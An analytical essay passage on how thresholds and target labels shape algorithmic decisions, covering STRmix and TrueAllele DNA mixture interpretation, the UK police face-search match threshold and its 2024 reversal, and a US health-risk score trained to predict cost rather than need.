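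One way to avoid choosing a number is to average over the possibilities. Kalafut and colleagues give this formula, in which LR₂ and LR₃ are the likelihood ratios for two and three contributors, and P₂ and P₃ are the probabilities of those numbers given the DNA profile, assuming that the defendant is not a contributor:

LR = LR₂ × P₂ + LR₃ × P₃

Here a ratio below 1 favours non-contribution. At 25 rfu, LR₂ is 0.000008 and LR₃ is 0.05. Kalafut and colleagues consider two contributors much more probable, so they expect an average close to LR₂. But LR₃ is so much larger that even a small P₃ matters. If P₃ is 1%, the average is about 0.0005, which favours non-contribution by a factor of about 2,000, compared with 125,000 for LR₂ alone. STRmix's own averaging function gave 0.00006, a factor of about 17,000. This formula would give that result if P₃ were only 0.1%. Averaging makes the uncertainty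 about the number of contributors explicit, but the result depends on a probability that is hard to judge by eye.

The software also largely determined which figure the analyst reported. STRmix calculates a range of plausible ratios but shows users only the lower bound. This bound is cautious when the ratio is above 1, because it understates the evidence against the defendant. Thompson pointed out that it gives the strongest support for non-contribution when the ratio is below 1. Kalafut and colleagues knew of no professional guidance on which bound to report in that situation, and said they were considering whether STRmix should show both. They prefer a single best estimate. At one point they give the reported result as 0.11, or about 9 in favour of non-contribution, without explaining how this relates to the reported 24. The two figures would be consistent if 0.11 was the best estimate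 and 1/24 the lower bound.

### Whether analysts should try other thresholds

Thompson recommended that analysts using STRmix on faint mixtures repeat the calculation at several thresholds and report any large differences. The prosecutor had asked for such a rerun during the case. According to Kalafut and colleagues, Thompson suggested it because he could see low peaks that matched the defendant. When the critics later lowered the threshold, the additional peaks made the evidence for the defendant much stronger, so the rerun could have hurt the prosecution.

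Kalafut and colleagues oppose the practice because an analyst who runs several versions gets several answers and can't tell from the case itself which is best. If she also varies the number of contributors and reports bounds, she could easily have 12 numbers, and lawyers would pick the ones they liked. Kalafut and colleagues compare the proposal to the Texas sharpshooter, who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the holes. Thompson had himself used this analogy to criticise DNA analysts.

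Thompson agreed that changing a threshold to get a desired result would be unethical. He wanted to find out whether the result was robust, and he accepted that only tests on samples from known people could show which threshold was more accurate. In later correspondence he argued that the reruns had vindicated him. Kalafut and colleagues saw some merit in this if the aim was to test the programs, but said that an analyst's aim is to produce a statistic that is reasonable to present in court.

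A laboratory could avoid most of the sharpshooter problem by deciding in advance which alternative thresholds to run on faint samples. It would keep its validated threshold for the main result and report the results from the others whatever they showed. This would not identify the best threshold, but it would have given the court useful information in the drug case, because every published rerun favoured non-contribution, including those with three contributors, while the strength of that support varied from about 3 to 30 million.

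In other cases, the side that the evidence favours may change too. Kalafut and colleagues report that in *New York v. Hillary*, a murder case, STRmix gave a ratio of about 300,000 in favour of the suspect having contributed DNA, while Perlin wrote in an email that TrueAllele had found no statistical support for a match. They think the threshold is a plausible reason for the difference. Cybergenetics' *How to use threshold-based DNA software on low-level mixture evidence* (2024) reports that STRmix favoured the defendant in that case at lower thresholds. Cybergenetics wants a threshold study whenever a laboratory uses STRmix on a faint mixture, which is close to what Thompson recommends. It exempts TrueAllele because that program has no such threshold, but a court might also want someone to vary TrueAllele's noise model and minimum ratios, since those are choices too.

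### What one report shows, and what two can add

A lawyer who had only the STRmix result would have seen moderately helpful evidence for the defendant. She could not have known from that result that including a few more peaks would make that evidence thousands of times stronger. The analyst knew the threshold and could see faint peaks on the chart, but he would have had to rerun the program to learn their effect. Kalafut and colleagues say that laboratories do not change settings in casework just to explore.

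A juror who saw only the TrueAllele result would have had little reason to suspect that another program could give a likelihood ratio of 24. Perlin and colleagues also cite a false negative rate of 1 in 222 million. TrueAllele calculates this rate from a modelled distribution of likelihood ratios, not from a record of past errors, so the rate relies on many of the same assumptions as the ratio itself.

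Comparing the programs showed that the threshold mattered, and the reruns measured how much. This method works best as an audit when the tester starts from one raw data file and changes one setting at a time. Agreement wouldn't prove that either program was right, since both could make the same mistake, and disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong, as with FST and reQBT. Kalafut and colleagues borrow the forensic scientist Charles Berger's analogy of two conflicting weather forecasts, from which we can learn little about tomorrow until we know how often each forecaster has been right.

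Mock samples can provide that record. In *A tale of two PG systems*, Greenspoon and colleagues (2024) ran both programs on 48 mixtures from two to four people and made 152 comparisons. In about 91% of the comparisons, the programs agreed on whether the result was supportive, non-supportive or inconclusive. Their results were closer when the researchers reran STRmix at 10 rfu. Two results can fall in the same category and still have a large difference in strength, like the one in the drug case.

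The strength of a program's ratios can be tested by checking whether they are well calibrated. If they are, a result of 24 in favour of non-contribution should occur 24 times as often among non-contributors as among contributors. Two programs can both pass this test and still give different ratios for the same sample, because one uses more of the data. Very large ratios are much harder to check. If TrueAllele's 1.2 million is well calibrated, at most one true contributor in 1.2 million should get a result that favours non-contribution that strongly, and no laboratory can prepare enough mixtures to observe that rate directly.

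In *DNA Mixture Interpretation*, a review of the field by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Butler, Iyer and colleagues (2024) similarly conclude that scientists assign likelihood ratios rather than measure them, and that no sample has a single true ratio. They still consider programs of this kind the best available tool for DNA mixtures, but say that a laboratory must support each use with tests on known samples of similar complexity and should clearly state the decisions behind the ratio. A good average record across many kinds of samples is not enough to show that a program is reliable for one faint mixture on a plastic bag.

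Butler and colleagues also want the test data to be public. Several laboratories invited the NIST team to inspect their validation studies privately, but the team declined. It reasoned that after a private inspection, people would just have to trust NIST instead of the laboratory, while published data would let them judge for themselves.

Proposed US Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would apply the reliability standard for expert testimony, Rule 702, to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert witness. The federal judiciary published the proposal in August 2025 and took public comments until February 2026. On the normal timetable for rule changes, the rule could not take effect before December 2027. It would probably have changed little in the drug case, because a DNA analyst testified and the judge could already examine his method under Rule 702.

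## The match threshold in the UK police face search

When a UK police officer runs a face search, a threshold determines whose photographs the officer sees. The Police National Database (PND) combines records from the 43 police forces in England and Wales with those of several other agencies. Its face search covers about 19 million custody photographs, which police take of people they detain. Police run about 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a test of the software. In 2024, police chiefs raised the threshold because the software made more errors for some groups than for others. They soon lowered it because officers were getting fewer leads.

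### From a photograph to a list of candidates

An officer starts with a picture of an unknown person, called the probe image, which may come from CCTV, a doorbell camera or social media. Software from Cognitec scores custody photographs for their similarity to the probe image and lists those with the highest scores. One setting limits the length of the list, and the other, the match threshold, is the score a photograph must exceed to be included.

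With a limit of 50 and no threshold, the officer always gets 50 candidates, even if the person has never been in custody and all 50 are wrong. A high threshold removes most of the wrong candidates and often leaves the list empty. But it can also remove the right person, especially if the probe image is dark or blurred, so an empty list doesn't prove the person is missing from the database. A score of 0.8 doesn't mean a match is 80% probable, because the score only measures how similar two images are.

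A trained operator compares the candidates with the probe image by eye and passes any match to the investigating officer, who checks it again. Police treat the result as intelligence, not evidence, and investigators must look for other support before acting on it.

### What the laboratory measured

The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, asked the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, to test the software. The laboratory published the results in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). The test used photographs of 401 volunteers from the police cadets or agencies for actors and extras. The researchers mixed custody-style photographs of the volunteers with about 180,000 real custody photographs from London's Metropolitan Police.

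They then measured sensitivity with 3,513 searches in which the reference images included another photograph of the same person. In another 3,914 searches, the reference images included no such photograph, so any search that returned a candidate counted as a false positive.

Without a threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches and second in two, and it could not process the remaining image. Finding people who were in the reference set was therefore easy with these images. The hard part was avoiding returning strangers when the person was absent, which depended on the threshold.

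| Threshold | Sensitivity, all | False positive rate, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

The last four columns are false positive rates. Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.85 found the right person in 5.5 more of every 100 searches and added almost no false positives. Lowering it from 0.80 to 0.75 found the right person in only 0.5 more, while the false positive rate rose by more than ten percentage points. On images this good, lowering the threshold below 0.80 gained little.

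### Unequal errors at a single threshold

At the 0.80 threshold, a returned candidate was much stronger evidence for some groups than for others that the person was in the reference set. For white subjects, sensitivity was 98.7% and the false positive rate was 0.04%, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 2,500. The ratio was about 18 for Black subjects and about 10 for Black women.

The figure of 2,500 is very uncertain because the standard error of the 0.04% is as large as the estimate. The widely reported finding that false positives were almost 100 times as frequent for Black women as for white women is uncertain for the same reason. It divides 9.9% by a rate of about 0.1%, which has a standard error of 0.1%. However, the differences between white subjects and both other groups were statistically significant, and so was the difference between Black women and Black men, whose false positive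 rate was 0.4%. Rates were also significantly higher for women and for people under 42.

The size of the disparity also depends on the measure used. At 0.70, the rate for Black women was about five times the rate for white women (71.6% against 14.9%), a smaller ratio than at 0.80. But the gap was almost 57 percentage points, compared with about ten at 0.80. Comparing only ratios would make the lower threshold look fairer, although far more searches for Black women would return a stranger.

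Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed every false positive in the test, but it made missed matches more common for some ethnic groups than for others. Sensitivity at that threshold was 97.9% for Asian subjects, 91.3% for white subjects and 86.9% for Black subjects, and 83.0% for Black men. A missed match may benefit the suspect, but the victim loses a chance of seeing the crime solved, while a false positive can bring someone unconnected to the crime under investigation.

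A person wrongly returned by a search is in the database but may have had nothing to do with the crime. The National Physical Laboratory therefore also counted whose photographs came up as the top candidate when the person in the probe image was not in the database. It weighted the results so that the mix of people in the probe images followed national arrest figures. Without a threshold, 4% of these wrong candidates were Black women and 47% were white men. At a threshold of 0.70, only 13% of searches returned anyone, but 9% of the wrong candidates were Black women and 29% were white men.

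Multiplying the shares by the 13% gives the effect on each group. Everyone was better off with the threshold, but it reduced the number of white men wrongly put at the top of a list by about 92%, and the number of Black women by about 70%. The laboratory also pointed out that the choice of probe images can affect the balance of the candidates more than bias in the algorithm does. If police search for more people from one group, more innocent members of that group will appear on the lists.

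### Why these are not the error rates in real searches

The test images were much better than most pictures from a crime. The photographers retook any picture that was blurred or showed closed eyes, and each image had about 200 pixels between the eyes. Some volunteers wore sunglasses or hats, and the lighting varied, but none of the images showed a distant figure on CCTV. The laboratory warned that image quality can change the range of scores for both true and false matches, so police may need different thresholds for different kinds of image.

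The PND also holds about 100 times as many custody photographs as the test set, so a search has many more chances to score a stranger above the threshold. If every comparison had the same independent chance of a false match, a false positive rate of 0.2% in the test would rise to about 19% in the PND. Real comparisons are not independent, so this calculation shows the direction of the effect but not its size.

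The test set was also balanced across demographic groups, which the PND probably is not. Each of six groups, including white men and Black women, supplied about 30,000 of the custody photographs. In the arrest figures that the laboratory used, white men make up 69% of the people in these six groups, and Black women 1%. If the PND has the same proportions, it contains about 13 million photographs of white men, over 400 times as many as the test set, and about 190,000 of Black women, six times as many. Most false candidates belong to the same group as the person in the probe image, so false positives would probably increase much more for white men than for Black women. The disparity in real searches could therefore be smaller than in the test, but the published table does not include enough information to calculate it.

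### The 2024 increase and its reversal

Police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates the forces, then ordered a higher match threshold. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey), which is based on the council's documents, reports that the NPCC reversed the order the following month after forces complained.

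HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, examined the episode in a November 2026 report. According to the summary of that report in Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, the council told chief constables about the change in November 2024 and lowered the setting again later that month. The two accounts are compatible if the council took some weeks to act on the September findings. November is the more specific date for the reversal, and either way the council reversed its order quickly.

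Raising the threshold cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. In its documents, the council acknowledged that the change "significantly reduces the impact of bias" across race, age and gender, but also recorded a serious loss of operational effectiveness. Forces complained that a once-effective tactic now gave them little of use.

Senior police officers knew what the threshold did and changed it twice on purpose, whereas the New York laboratory's analysts could not see which loci FST had deleted. The police decision was implicit in another way, because people outside the police who were responsible for its effects had no part in it. Neither the police nor the Home Office had told the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), about the bias. The Home Office published the laboratory's results in December 2025 and said that it had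 acted on them. The public learned of the reversal about a week later from Wilding and Boffey. William Webster, the commissioner who oversees police use of biometrics and surveillance cameras, responded that oversight depends on the timely publication of research and that regulators need to know about risks of bias.

The Home Office and the council refused to tell the journalists the current threshold. The Home Office did say that, at the setting police use, the software returns the true match in over 99% of searches where one exists. If that figure comes from the published test, the threshold must be below 0.85, because sensitivity at 0.85 was only 97.4%. Police could be using 0.80, a lower threshold or none. The Home Office also wrote that, at this setting, the software is more likely to wrongly include people from some groups in its results "in a limited set of circumstances", but did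 not describe those circumstances.

### How many good leads the higher threshold cost

The forces' complaint has some merit. A possible match can lead police to a rapist or help them identify someone who has died, and a tool that returns nothing in 86% of searches is less useful than one that returns something in more than half. But the fall from 56% to 14% doesn't show how many of the missing leads were useful, because a stranger's photograph counts as a possible match in these figures, just as the right person's does.

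The table gives two invented sets of conditions, each of which would produce the fall. In one, the software works almost as well on real images as it did in the test. In the other, real images are much worse, so the higher threshold removes most true matches. In both, for simplicity, the higher threshold lets no strangers through. The last five rows are numbers per 100 searches.

| | Good images | Poor images |
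|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, higher threshold | 90% | 30% |
| Sensitivity, lower threshold | 99% | 90% |
| People searched for who are in the database | 15.6 | 46.7 |
| Right person returned, higher threshold | 14 | 14 |
| Right person returned, lower threshold | 15.4 | 42 |
| Only strangers returned, lower threshold | 40.6 | 14 |
| True matches lost by raising the threshold | 1.4 | 28 |

With good images, the police chiefs' reversal recovered 1.4 true matches per 100 searches and added 40.6 searches that returned only strangers, or 29 for each true match. With poor images, it recovered 28 true matches and added 14 such searches, or one for every two true matches. Many people would object to the lower threshold in the first case and accept it in the second. The real figures could lie between or outside these.

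To find out, forces would have to record whether each candidate turned out to be the right person. Inspectors found in 2026 that forces often lacked the information to judge how much face searches contributed to investigations, and generally could not show that the searches had improved their performance. Police were by then making more than 300,000 search requests a year. Two forces made over 25,000 requests in the year to March 2026, while several made fewer than 1,000.

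Relying on complaints also tends to favour a lower threshold. An officer notices when a search that used to return candidates returns none, but a wrong candidate looks like a lead, and the officer may spend a day on it before dropping it. People usually have no way of knowing that a search returned their photograph, so those most affected by false positives are the least likely to complain.

Pete Fussey, a professor who independently reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. He also thought that wrong matches waste police time. That matters even to someone who cares only about solving crimes, because each extra candidate takes time that an officer could have spent on other evidence.

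### Whether human review makes up for a low threshold

Police and the Home Office rely mainly on the people who check the candidates. People decide whom to investigate, and after the test the police reissued their training and guidance to remind operators of this. By November 2025, the council had received no reports from forces of wrongful arrests resulting from PND face searches. But nobody knows how many people officers have questioned after a wrong match, and the inspectorate could not establish with certainty whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrest.

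Operator review removes many wrong candidates, but the laboratory did not measure how many. The task is harder than comparing two random faces because the software picks from 19 million photographs those that look most like the probe image. The strangers on the list are therefore the ones an operator is most likely to mistake for the right person.

Even good reviewers may leave the disparity between groups unchanged. Suppose they reject every stranger in 95% of the searches that return only strangers, whatever the group. At a threshold of 0.80, the rate in the test would fall from 9.9% to about 0.5% for Black women, and from about 0.1% to 0.005% for white women. Far fewer people would come under suspicion, but a search for a Black woman would still be about 100 times as likely as a search for a white woman to end with the reviewer accepting a stranger. To reduce the ratio, reviewers would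 have to be better at rejecting strangers in the groups for which the software makes the most errors.

The design of the search can also affect how much evidence an officer demands before accepting a match. A candidate from a high-threshold search is informative because the threshold excludes most strangers. A candidate is much weaker evidence when the threshold is low, but the officer still sees a photograph on a list. If police chiefs lower the threshold and officers keep their old habits, officers will trust candidates too much. A system could counter this by showing, next to each result, how often searches at that threshold return someone when the right person is not in the database. The officer would then know to look again or find more evidence.

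In 2026 the Home Office surveyed 779 PND users, or 13% of those eligible. According to Biometric Update, nearly two-thirds could not recall any training on face recognition in the past year. A match does not meet the legal standard for evidence of identification, but about a third of officers were wrong or unsure about this. The 13% who answered may not be typical of all users, but the inspectorate, HMICFRS, found similar problems by other means. It warned in *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* that some less experienced investigators did not understand that they had to corroborate a possible match.

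These investigators are often not the trained operators who run the searches. Guidance and training are mostly for operators, and less experienced investigators are more likely to request a search. The operator, who sees the whole list, may therefore understand its limits, but the investigator deciding what to do next receives one photograph and a colleague's opinion. Inspectors found a small number of cases in which officers had relied too heavily on the technology and taken inappropriate action, according to LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*.

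Forces are also supposed to audit 1% of their face search records, but only 12 of the 43 forces could show that they had done so, according to the council's figures reported by LBC. Two had audited the correct number and ten had audited more. Of the rest, seven had not appointed an auditor, two had auditors who could not access the PND, and 22 had sent in an incomplete return or none.

The ICO also found gaps when it audited five forces, and in *Facial recognition in policing* it described the results as a mixed picture. Greater Manchester Police had no policy for using the PND, according to Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations*. The Home Office and the council told the ICO they were dealing with the software's unequal error rates through training, oversight reports, equality assessments and a replacement algorithm.

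The campaign group Big Brother Watch concluded from the inspection that police should not keep using the software at "biased settings" with so few safeguards. Its legal officer accepted that this kind of search may have a place if the law limits it as it limits DNA and fingerprinting. The inspectorate called face searching a valuable and proportionate tool when officers use it appropriately, and noted that it reduces the need to publish suspects' pictures in the media. It had earlier urged forces to search more often.

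The case for human review would be stronger if all reviewers knew the limits of a match and forces checked their work. The 2024 reversal came before the inspectorate had established that either was true. Police could have kept the higher threshold for routine searches and allowed a lower one for serious crimes if officers recorded a reason and a second reviewer checked the match. This would follow from the cost formula, since a missed match matters more in a murder inquiry than in a shoplifting case.

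### The published threshold for live cameras

Police have been more open about live face recognition, which compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of wanted people. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, some live systems use a threshold of 0.6. With that setting, the Metropolitan Police received 2,077 alerts in 2024–25. Of these, 2,067 were correct, and 962 arrests followed. The false positive rate was 0.0003%.

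Each algorithm has its own scale of scores, so the 0.6 threshold for live cameras is not directly comparable with the 0.8 threshold for the PND, and the lower number doesn't mean that police accept weaker matches from live cameras. The error rates are also calculated differently. The live rate is a share of the millions of faces that pass a camera, while the PND rate is a share of searches, each of which compares one face with the whole database.

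The positive predictive value is easier to interpret. In the live figures it was 99.5%, so about one alert in 200 was wrong. An outsider can calculate this because the police recorded whether each alert was correct, which an officer can find out by stopping the person and checking who they are. But the stop itself can harm someone who was wrongly flagged. Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime activist, told reporters that police detained him for 30 minutes after a live camera misidentified him, and he is suing the Metropolitan Police.

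The figures for live facial recognition show how often an alert was right, but not how many wanted people walked past without an alert because their match scores fell below the threshold. For the Police National Database (PND), police have published neither the threshold nor the share of candidates who turned out to be the right person.

### A new algorithm and a planned law

The Home Office has chosen an algorithm from the company Idemia for a new national face-matching service. It originally expected the algorithm to come into use in 2026. On 4 November, in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the Home Office said that forces would be able to roll out the algorithm from 2027 and called it "without bias".

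The Home Office's earlier *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's test of the Idemia algorithm is more careful. It reports that at some settings the algorithm is highly accurate and its performance does not vary significantly between groups. The finding of no bias therefore applies to the algorithm at particular thresholds. Cognitec's false positive rates did not differ significantly between groups at 0.85 either, because there were too few false positives to compare. The new algorithm may well be much better, but whether it treats people equally in practice will still depend on the threshold police choose.

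The Home Office said it would base the recommended settings on the laboratory's results and other evidence, and would monitor accuracy and fairness once the service was running. It added that police could consider any necessary national changes to the settings "as a matter of operational policy". That would let them respond to complaints about lost leads as they did in 2024.

The planned law would add outside checks. The government wants an independent watchdog that can monitor police use of these technologies and, in extreme cases, seek a court injunction to stop a force using them. Police technologies would have to pass rigorous independent tests for bias by age, gender and race, and forces would have to follow a statutory code of practice. In its response to a public consultation, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), the Home Office said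 the new body would take over and expand the work of existing overseers.

A test before purchase would not have prevented the 2024 reversal, because the council changed only the threshold, not the software. The code of practice could deal with this by requiring police to publish the threshold, record the reasons for any change and notify the watchdog before lowering it. The Home Office did not say in its November announcement who would approve such a change.

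## A health-needs score that predicted cost

Police chiefs in the UK could change whose photographs officers saw by moving one threshold. Moving a threshold would not have fixed the commercial risk score that US health systems used to find patients in need of extra care, because the score ranked patients by how much they were likely to cost.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the score using records from 2013 to 2015. Health systems used the score to choose patients for care management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers applied scores of this type to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

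### Equal scores and unequal health

The model's target label was a patient's total medical spending in the next year. The model predicted this from a year of insurance claims, which included diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race. At the health system in the study, a score above the 97th percentile automatically identified a patient for enrolment. Patients above the 55th percentile were referred to their primary care doctor, who received background information and considered whether the programme would help them.

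The researchers compared 6,079 patients who identified as Black with 43,539 who identified as White. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

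Someone who only counted the patients of each race above the 97th percentile could have missed this. Black patients were much sicker on average than White patients, with 1.9 chronic conditions each compared with 1.2. But they made up 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile and only 11.9% of the sample, so the score might have seemed to favour them.

Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation to show how the disparity affected places in the programme. They repeatedly replaced a White patient just above the threshold with a Black patient just below it if the Black patient had more chronic conditions, until the patients on either side were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients above the 97th percentile from 17.7% to 46.5%.

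The 46.5% figure measures the disparity. It does not forecast what a better model would do, because the simulation used the conditions patients turned out to have, which is information no model would have in advance. The simulation also gave places only to Black patients, although some White patients below the threshold must have been sicker than some above it.

### Why cost and need come apart

Suppose Ana and Bill are equally ill, and each needs $10,000 of care next year. Ana lives near a clinic and gets all of it. Bill can't easily take time off work, so he misses appointments and gets only $7,000 worth. Carol is less ill, needs $8,000 of care and gets all of it. A model that predicts all three costs perfectly will rank Ana first, Carol second and Bill last, although Bill needs more help than Carol. Kusner and Loftus (2020) point out in *The long road to fairer algorithms* that treatment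 people can't get is, by definition, cheaper.

The hospital's records showed the same gap. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, and $1,144 less when the researchers matched patients by specific illness. Black patients had less surgery and saw fewer specialists, but had more emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so lack of coverage doesn't explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several other causes, including transport, work and childcare, lower trust in the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients.

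The model predicted cost well for both Black and White patients. Among patients with scores in the top 5%, care later cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. At the median score, the figures were $5,147 and $4,995. Because care for Black patients cost less than care for White patients in the same health, accurate cost predictions gave Black patients scores that were too low for their needs.

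The label a model is trained to predict defines what its score means. The manufacturer trained this model to predict spending, and so defined a high-risk patient as one who would cost a lot the following year. Doctors and managers who read the score as a measure of health need were using that definition, usually without having agreed to it.

### What the audit needed

The audit needed three things for the same patients: their scores, their later costs and independent measures of their health. The researchers took costs from insurance claims, and took diagnoses, laboratory results and blood pressure from medical records. They then tested whether the score was equally well calibrated for both groups:

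E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

Here R is the score, Y is an outcome, and E[Y | R, Black] is the average outcome among Black patients with that score. When Y was cost, the two sides were roughly equal. When Y was the number of chronic conditions, the left side was larger. Comparing the costs of equally ill patients showed that the gap came from the label. The researchers also checked whether the programme had improved high-scoring patients' health enough to distort the comparison, and ruled out a large effect.

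The audit did not require the source code, whereas finding the exact rule in New York's DNA software did. Brookings' *To stop algorithmic bias, we first have to define it* recommends this kind of audit to regulators partly because it doesn't expose trade secrets. But the auditor needs health records, which outside researchers rarely have. Health systems had those records, but according to Brookings, they, the manufacturers and regulators had all missed the problem.

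One reason is that the usual checks compare a model's predictions with its own target label, and this model would have passed them. Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, conclude that no automated check can reveal a wrong label, because a person must first say what the model ought to predict. In their imagined example, the head of a hospital team calls the software a "risk engine" and is confused when asked which variable it predicts, though the answer is in the developer's promotional materials.

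The label was also an industry convention. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms, including this one, it measured their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. A vendor that switched to a health label would probably have done worse in that comparison.

### How little the doctors' review changed

The doctors who reviewed referred patients could have used information from the patients' medical records to favour the sicker ones. The programme enrolled 1.3% of the sample, and 19.2% of those enrolled were Black. Choosing patients at random within each band of scores would have made that share 18.3%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

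Those enrolled accounted for 3.3% of all active chronic conditions, compared with 3.4% under random selection. If the programme had chosen the patients with the most predicted conditions within each band, it would have covered 6.4% of the conditions, and 26.9% of those enrolled would have been Black. A reviewer with a good measure of health could therefore have undone much of the damage while still using the cost score. The doctors did not fully control enrolment, which also depended on administrative rules such as which practice a patient attended. Still, these figures give little reason to rely on human review to correct a label that the reviewers may not know about.

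### Training on other labels

The researchers trained three new models in the same way, again without race, and changed only the target label. One predicted total cost, another avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third the number of chronic conditions that would flare up in the year. They tested the models on the third of the data not used for training. The table describes the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's score.

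| Target label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

With chronic conditions as the label instead of total cost, the model captured 41% more of the conditions and 27% less of the cost. Obermeyer and colleagues describe the models' performance as notably similar, apart from the racial mix, but these differences would give an insurer that wanted to identify its most expensive patients a reason to prefer the original label.

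That reason is weaker for care management programmes, which work mainly by preventing emergencies and increase spending on primary care and help at home. A manager who cared only about saving money should therefore have preferred the avoidable-cost label, which also raised the Black share of the group by half.

The researchers first contacted the manufacturer after finishing their analysis. The manufacturer repeated the work on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients, and confirmed the result. It counted 48,772 more active chronic conditions in Black patients than in White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then kept the same sample, predictors and training process, but replaced the cost label with an index that combined predictions of health and cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. In 2019 they were still working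 on a better label for a future version of the product.

### Why a different threshold would not have helped

Changing the threshold changes how many patients get a place but not their order, which depends on the target label. If the programme has room for two of the three patients in the example, it takes Ana and Carol. A lower threshold adds Bill but keeps Carol, and a higher one leaves only Ana, so no threshold selects only the two sickest patients. The hospital's data showed the same problem, since the simulated correction increased the share of Black patients selected at every threshold above the 50th percentile.

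A lower threshold for Black patients would have changed the racial mix of the programme. But it would have used race explicitly, and the score would still have ranked patients by predicted cost within each group. If Bill and Carol were both Black, or both White, Carol would still rank above Bill.

The cost formula for choosing a threshold also can't correct for a label that measures spending instead of health needs. When it is applied to a well-calibrated probability of high spending, it gives the best threshold for finding expensive patients. A hospital that replaces the label still has to decide how many people to enrol, so someone needs to review both the label and the number enrolled.

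### How common the problem is

Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues report from their work with dozens of organisations that bias comes far more often from models trained to predict the wrong outcome than from models that predict the right outcome badly for some groups. This is an impression, not a count, and organisations that ask for help with bias may not be typical.

A later review looked for the problem in published research. Kernahan, Bartels and colleagues (2025), in *Burying the Lead*, searched for papers from January 2023 to June 2024 on machine-learning tools that use the free text in patients' records to support clinical decisions. Ten papers met their criteria. For each, they worked out what the model would have to predict to serve the stated clinical goal, and compared this with the actual target label. They found a mismatch in three:

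- A tool for sorting referrals to ear, nose and throat specialists was meant to follow the hospital's official priority criteria. Its developers trained it on past decisions that often had not followed them.
- A tool for detecting depression in cancer patients, a condition that doctors often miss, used recorded diagnoses as its label. Patients whose depression doctors had missed therefore counted as not depressed.
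- A tool for choosing the best treatment for lower back pain predicted which treatment patients had been referred for. The data did not show whether it had worked.

Three out of ten papers is a weak basis for a general estimate. Even if the ten were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Kernahan and colleagues say they can't infer how common the problem is, and they report only that they observed no mismatch in the other seven papers. All ten papers describe the development of tools that may not be in use at hospitals.

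The three cases are more useful for showing how a known limitation gets left out of short descriptions of a tool. Each team acknowledged the problem in its paper and continued because the model could still serve another purpose, such as saving time or testing a new source of data. The back pain paper's abstract refers to "suggesting optimal treatments", although the team wrote elsewhere that it could not tell whether patients had received the right treatment. A hospital manager who read only the abstract would not know what the model predicted.

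### When a proxy is the only workable label

Developers often use a proxy, a recorded outcome that stands in for the one they want, because they have nothing better. Health has no single measure, and even a named illness such as sepsis needs a definition before a model can predict it. Spending, by contrast, is recorded in every insurance claim. In the referral case, relabelling enough old records by hand would have taken more time than the project had. For back pain, a better label would require following patients long enough to learn whether their treatment had worked.

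The measures that Obermeyer and colleagues preferred are proxies too. A count of chronic conditions gives mild and severe illnesses equal weight, and it includes only conditions that a doctor has diagnosed. If Black patients were less likely to get a diagnosis, the count would understate their needs, and the true disparity would be larger than the one in the study. Need is also a proxy for benefit. Health systems assume that the sickest patients gain most from care management, but testing this would require estimating how much each patient would improve with and without it.

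So using a proxy is not a fault in itself. That defence is much stronger for the back pain tool than for the cost score, because the records needed to build a better label for the score already existed. The defence also doesn't justify calling a prediction of spending a measure of health need. Listing the actual target label next to the intended one would take a vendor almost no effort. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* includes an explicit question about whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs.

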